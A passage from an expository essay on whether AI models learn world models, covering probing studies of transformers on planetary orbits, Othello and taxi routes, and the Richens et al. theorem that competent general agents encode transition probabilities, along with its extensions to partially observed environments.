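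The states of planets vary continuously, so the researchers instead compared the transformer with a simple model that received the true state. Once fine-tuned on 100 tasks, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a planet, then used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

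F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance. When a simple model received the true state, the same software recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But the software returns a formula for any set of predictions, so the strange formulas are better evidence of poor predictions than of five strange laws in the transformer.

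In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these codes with an R² of 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too low for calculating distances and forces.

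New transformers were trained on the coordinates themselves, with noise added so that the models would learn to cope with their own small errors. What these models represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the probes recovered the forces with an R² of 0.999, but the shape of the orbit with only about 0.9.

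A standard approximation from physics explains the difference. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that sees only two positions needs the planet's acceleration, which comes from the force, to predict the next one. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The 100-position model's predictions were more accurate. The ellipse is also a fact about the planet's path, which weakens the idea that a model without Newton's law has learned only regularities in its data. But unlike the law of force, the ellipse would not help if a second star came close. Liu and colleagues' task was also easier than the original because every planet orbited an identical sun, so a model didn't have to work out any masses.

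Vafa and colleagues also tried three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Since these models had been trained on a great deal of physics text, they probably failed to recognise that a law they had learned applied here. All three date from the first half of 2025, so the result is only weak evidence about current models.

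### States that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their models grouped together states with the same legal next moves. In Othello, different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned a different kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

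Beckmann and colleagues found a similar result in the taxi model. For 91% of junctions, the model's internal pattern was closer to the average for junctions with the same exits than to the average for any other group. The model they followed through training learned these groups first and individual junctions later. The grouping also limits the errors that follow when the model mistakes one junction for another, because the next turn is often still legal and the model can recover its position from earlier turns.

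This grouping is a plausible first step for a learner whose data consist of actions, since places first differ in what it can do next. The grouping becomes a fault if the learner stops there, for example by never separating the two northern junctions in the four-junction grid. The taxi model, however, went on to separate most of its junctions.

The Othello transformer also seems to have learned more than its scores on the inductive-bias probe suggest. Training on games left its score for respecting state unchanged at about 0.70 and lowered its score for distinguishing state from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet on a new task, judging which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer not first trained on games.

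## What a general agent must have learned: a theorem

The experiments on taxi routes and board games show what particular networks learned, but not whether another agent could be just as capable without learning how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to predict what its actions will do. This limits a strategy that the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991, in which an agent keeps sensing and acting, and uses the world as its own best model instead of learning how it works.

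### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent fully observes the current state at every step. For any two states, some sequence of actions leads from the first to the second. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

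The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these as sub-goals in a fixed order. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

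An agent is a policy, a rule that picks an action given the goal and everything that has happened so far. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design, only that it doesn't choose at random and that it is competent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

for every goal of depth up to n. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. From the policy of any such agent, with n greater than 1, one can calculate estimates P̂ that satisfy

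|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √[ 2 P(s′ | s, a) (1 − P(s′ | s, a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When δ is very small and n is very large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). More competent agents and longer goals therefore give more accurate models. Even an agent with a high failure rate gives an accurate model if n is large enough, because the error bound shrinks towards zero as n grows for any δ below 1.

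### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. An experimenter gives it a goal with two alternatives. It can press the left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press the right button and then have the door open more than k times. After each push, the robot has to go back and try again. It can't influence how often the door opens, so the only decision that matters is which button to press. These are the chances of success for a robot that carries out everything else perfectly:

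| k | Left button: at most k openings | Right button: more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0.29 | 0.71 | right |
| 68 | 0.37 | 0.63 | right |
| 69 | 0.45 | 0.55 | right |
| 70 | 0.54 | 0.46 | left |
| 71 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 72 | 0.70 | 0.30 | left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at k = 70. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.695. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for making the push and one for its outcome, and the button adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 201. For this depth and δ = 0, the theorem allows an error of up to about 0.046.

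We can learn almost as much from a much less competent agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent may press the worse button only when that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch anywhere from 68 to 72, which gives estimates between 0.675 and 0.715.

The experimenter only needs to know which button the agent would press for each k, so the robot never has to touch the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

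The agent doesn't have to learn about rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so in 100 pushes. The best choice is then "at most k times" even when k is zero, just as it would be if the door never fell off. To find out whether the agent knows about such an event, the experimenter would need to give it much longer goals.

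### Goals that last one step

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. Suppose a red button turns on a lamp 90% of the time and a green button 20%. An agent that wants the lamp on at the next step presses red. It would also press red if the chances were 51% and 50%, so its choice shows which button is better but not how well either works. The proof shows that even when an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, its choices can be consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for each individual probability. The goal with the door avoids this problem because it compares different numbers of successes for the same action.

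O'Regan and Noë's homing missile could be a one-step agent. At each moment it only has to choose the turn most likely to keep the aeroplane in view. It could master its sensorimotor contingencies, in O'Regan and Noë's sense, without learning how likely each turn is to work.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

The experiments used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could lead from a given state to at most five others. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount.

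They replaced the counting goals with simpler ones about unbroken runs. For an outcome with a probability of 0.7, ten successes in a row have a chance of 0.028. That is less than the chance of two failures in a row (0.09) but slightly more than the chance of three (0.027). An agent that prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures, has therefore revealed roughly how likely the outcome is. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

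| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than about 100 hardly helped, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned.

The agents did not meet the theorem's condition, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. Some of the failures may matter less than they seem. If each success has a probability of 0.7, the chance of 100 in a row is about 3 in 10 million billion. Choosing the wrong one of two such unlikely alternatives makes no practical difference, but it can count as an almost total failure because δ compares the agent with the best possible one.

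A more serious limit is that these agents planned with an explicit model, which they had estimated from their experience. The experiments show that the procedure can recover a model an agent is known to have. They don't test it on the more interesting case, an agent that has learned to act without an explicit model.

### Does the agent contain the model?

The theorem rules out general competence without predictive information, at least in environments that meet its assumptions. It doesn't settle whether the agent "contains" a model, although the conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*. For example, the door robot might run on the list "press right for k up to 69, press left from 70". The list includes no probability, and the robot can't use it to predict the next push. But anyone who knows that the list is correct can work out that the door opens on about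 70% of pushes.

Richens and colleagues accept this distinction. They write that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that the theorem doesn't settle what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* includes policies that implicitly contain a model among the many things people now call world models. Enactivists such as Myin could also accept the theorem, and compare the agent to a planet from whose orbit we can infer Newton's law.

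Unlike a planet, however, a general agent can take on new goals. Cifuentes points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real agent could store a separate answer for each one. A general agent of limited size would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This makes an internal model likely, but the theorem doesn't prove that the agent has one, and researchers would still need probes and edits to find it.

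They would also need those methods for agents that have a model but use it badly. An agent like the taxi model trained on random walks could fail the competence condition, and the theorem would then imply nothing about its map.

The theorem's goals also limit what we can conclude from it about ordinary agents. Choosing between "at most 69 times" and "more than 69 times" is close to answering a question about a probability, so it is not very surprising that a good answer reveals one. The proof needs only a small set of such goals. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work, but they haven't identified any that resemble everyday tasks.

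A policy can contain little information about the environment if the agent has narrower aims. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains as much information about the environment as it takes to specify one action for each state. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full model lists 2,000 probabilities. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) covers an intermediate case, where an agent performs well on goals that involve only some of its possible actions. Its policy then encodes a partial model that is accurate for those actions.

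### Why full observation matters

In a fully observed environment, the agent's observation is the environment state, so a table of which observation follows each observation and action is a complete world model. This table is also a set of sensorimotor contingencies, like those Maye and Engel's robot learned, but with a history of only one step. An agent that has learned the world and one that has learned only regularities in its observations and actions would therefore have learned the same thing, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show whether an agent keeps track of hidden objects, since there are none in such an environment.

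The recovered model also doesn't have to describe objects. Ten cupboard doors that can each be open or shut give a kitchen 1,024 states. The theorem implies that a general agent's policy determines how likely each action is to lead from one of these states to another, but not that any part of the agent represents a particular door. Richens and colleagues add that when a state has two parts, the transition probabilities generally don't determine whether one part affects the other at the same moment. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent would need that knowledge to cope with changes to the environment itself.

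### When the agent can't see everything

Several papers from 2026 extend the theorem to environments that the agent observes only in part. Cifuentes keeps goals that refer to the true states and also allows agents to choose at random. This version requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

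Surprisingly, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the door robot is blind and can't tell whether the door has opened. With no deadline, it can wander and push at random until it has made its 100 pushes. But it still has to press the right button first, and for that it needs to know how often the door opens. It could then achieve the goal without ever noticing that it had. Designers often set goals that depend on states the agent can't see, such as when they reward it according to the true state of a simulator. The result no longer holds if the goals refer only to observations. Cifuentes notes that when all states look the same, an agent can then be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions between them.

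In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent must remember to achieve goals about observations. The goals are bets on the if-then questions that Littman and colleagues used to define predictive states. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain sequence of actions, and then the actions are carried out. Suppose the observation has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another, although the agent's latest observation is the same in both. An agent with the same memory after both histories must bet the same way, so it wins half the time on average, while an agent that distinguished them would win 90% of the time. To do well on such bets on average, an agent therefore needs a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

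Simple bets don't reveal the whole predictive state, because an agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi shows that the probabilities can be recovered if the agent can choose between the bet and lotteries with known chances. An agent that prefers the bet to a lottery with a 75% chance of winning must consider the observation it bets on more than 75% likely. But these probabilities are still only about observations, so no set of bets could make an agent distinguish the four-cell corridor from the eight-cell one.

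Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. They assume that an experimenter can repeatedly reset the environment and return the agent to roughly the same situation. The model they recover from an optimal agent is again a model of its observations.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must work out which of several environments it is in. Suppose two houses look identical, but at a junction the way out is left in one and right in the other. An agent that reliably gets out of both must have something different in its memory at the junction in each house. Unlike the original theorem, this result concerns the agent's internal state directly. It is also close to the test of whether an agent keeps track of what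 is out of view, because the agent needs a fact that its current observation doesn't show.

The requirement covers only differences that call for different actions. If the houses differed in some other way, such as how long a harmless door takes to close, the agent could treat them as the same. Having different memories for the two houses also doesn't mean that the agent has a model of either. To decode a model from the memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate how well the agent could do on a set of extra goals. They choose these goals to test predictions one step ahead.

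### A model of the surroundings or of the whole system

A model recovered from a stream of actions and observations may describe the agent's habits as much as its surroundings. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any actions the agent might take. An agent model predicts actions for any observations the agent might receive. A joint model predicts the stream that this agent and this environment produce together.

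Their example works like a coin in a closed box. One action tosses the coin again, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the coin that is right, say, 80% of the time. After a toss and a reading of heads, the coin has an 80% chance of being heads. If the agent leaves the coin alone and gets heads again, the chance rises to 94%, and after a third reading of heads it is over 98%. Each of these beliefs gives a different forecast for the next reading, and the agent can leave the coin alone any number of times, so a complete environment model needs infinitely many states.

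Now suppose that the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice. Long runs of readings never occur, so the joint model needs only five states. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model always determines an environment model that covers only the actions this agent might take. In the example, that model has the same five states, plus one for actions this agent would never take.

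A small latent state that predicts an agent's stream perfectly may therefore model the coupled system of agent and surroundings rather than the surroundings alone. To find out, an experimenter has to test the model on actions the agent doesn't usually take, such as leaving the coin alone ten times. MuZero's model and the taxi model trained on shortest routes both did badly on such tests.

An agent with a wide range of goals can rely less on such habits. The goals in the theorem by Richens and colleagues can require any action in any state, repeatedly, so a model that covered only the agent's usual behaviour would not be enough. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the coin, because the coin is hidden, but adding goals can still require a fuller model. If one goal were to be 99.9% sure which side was up, the agent would have to leave the coin alone for longer and keep count of the readings,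 which would take more than five states.
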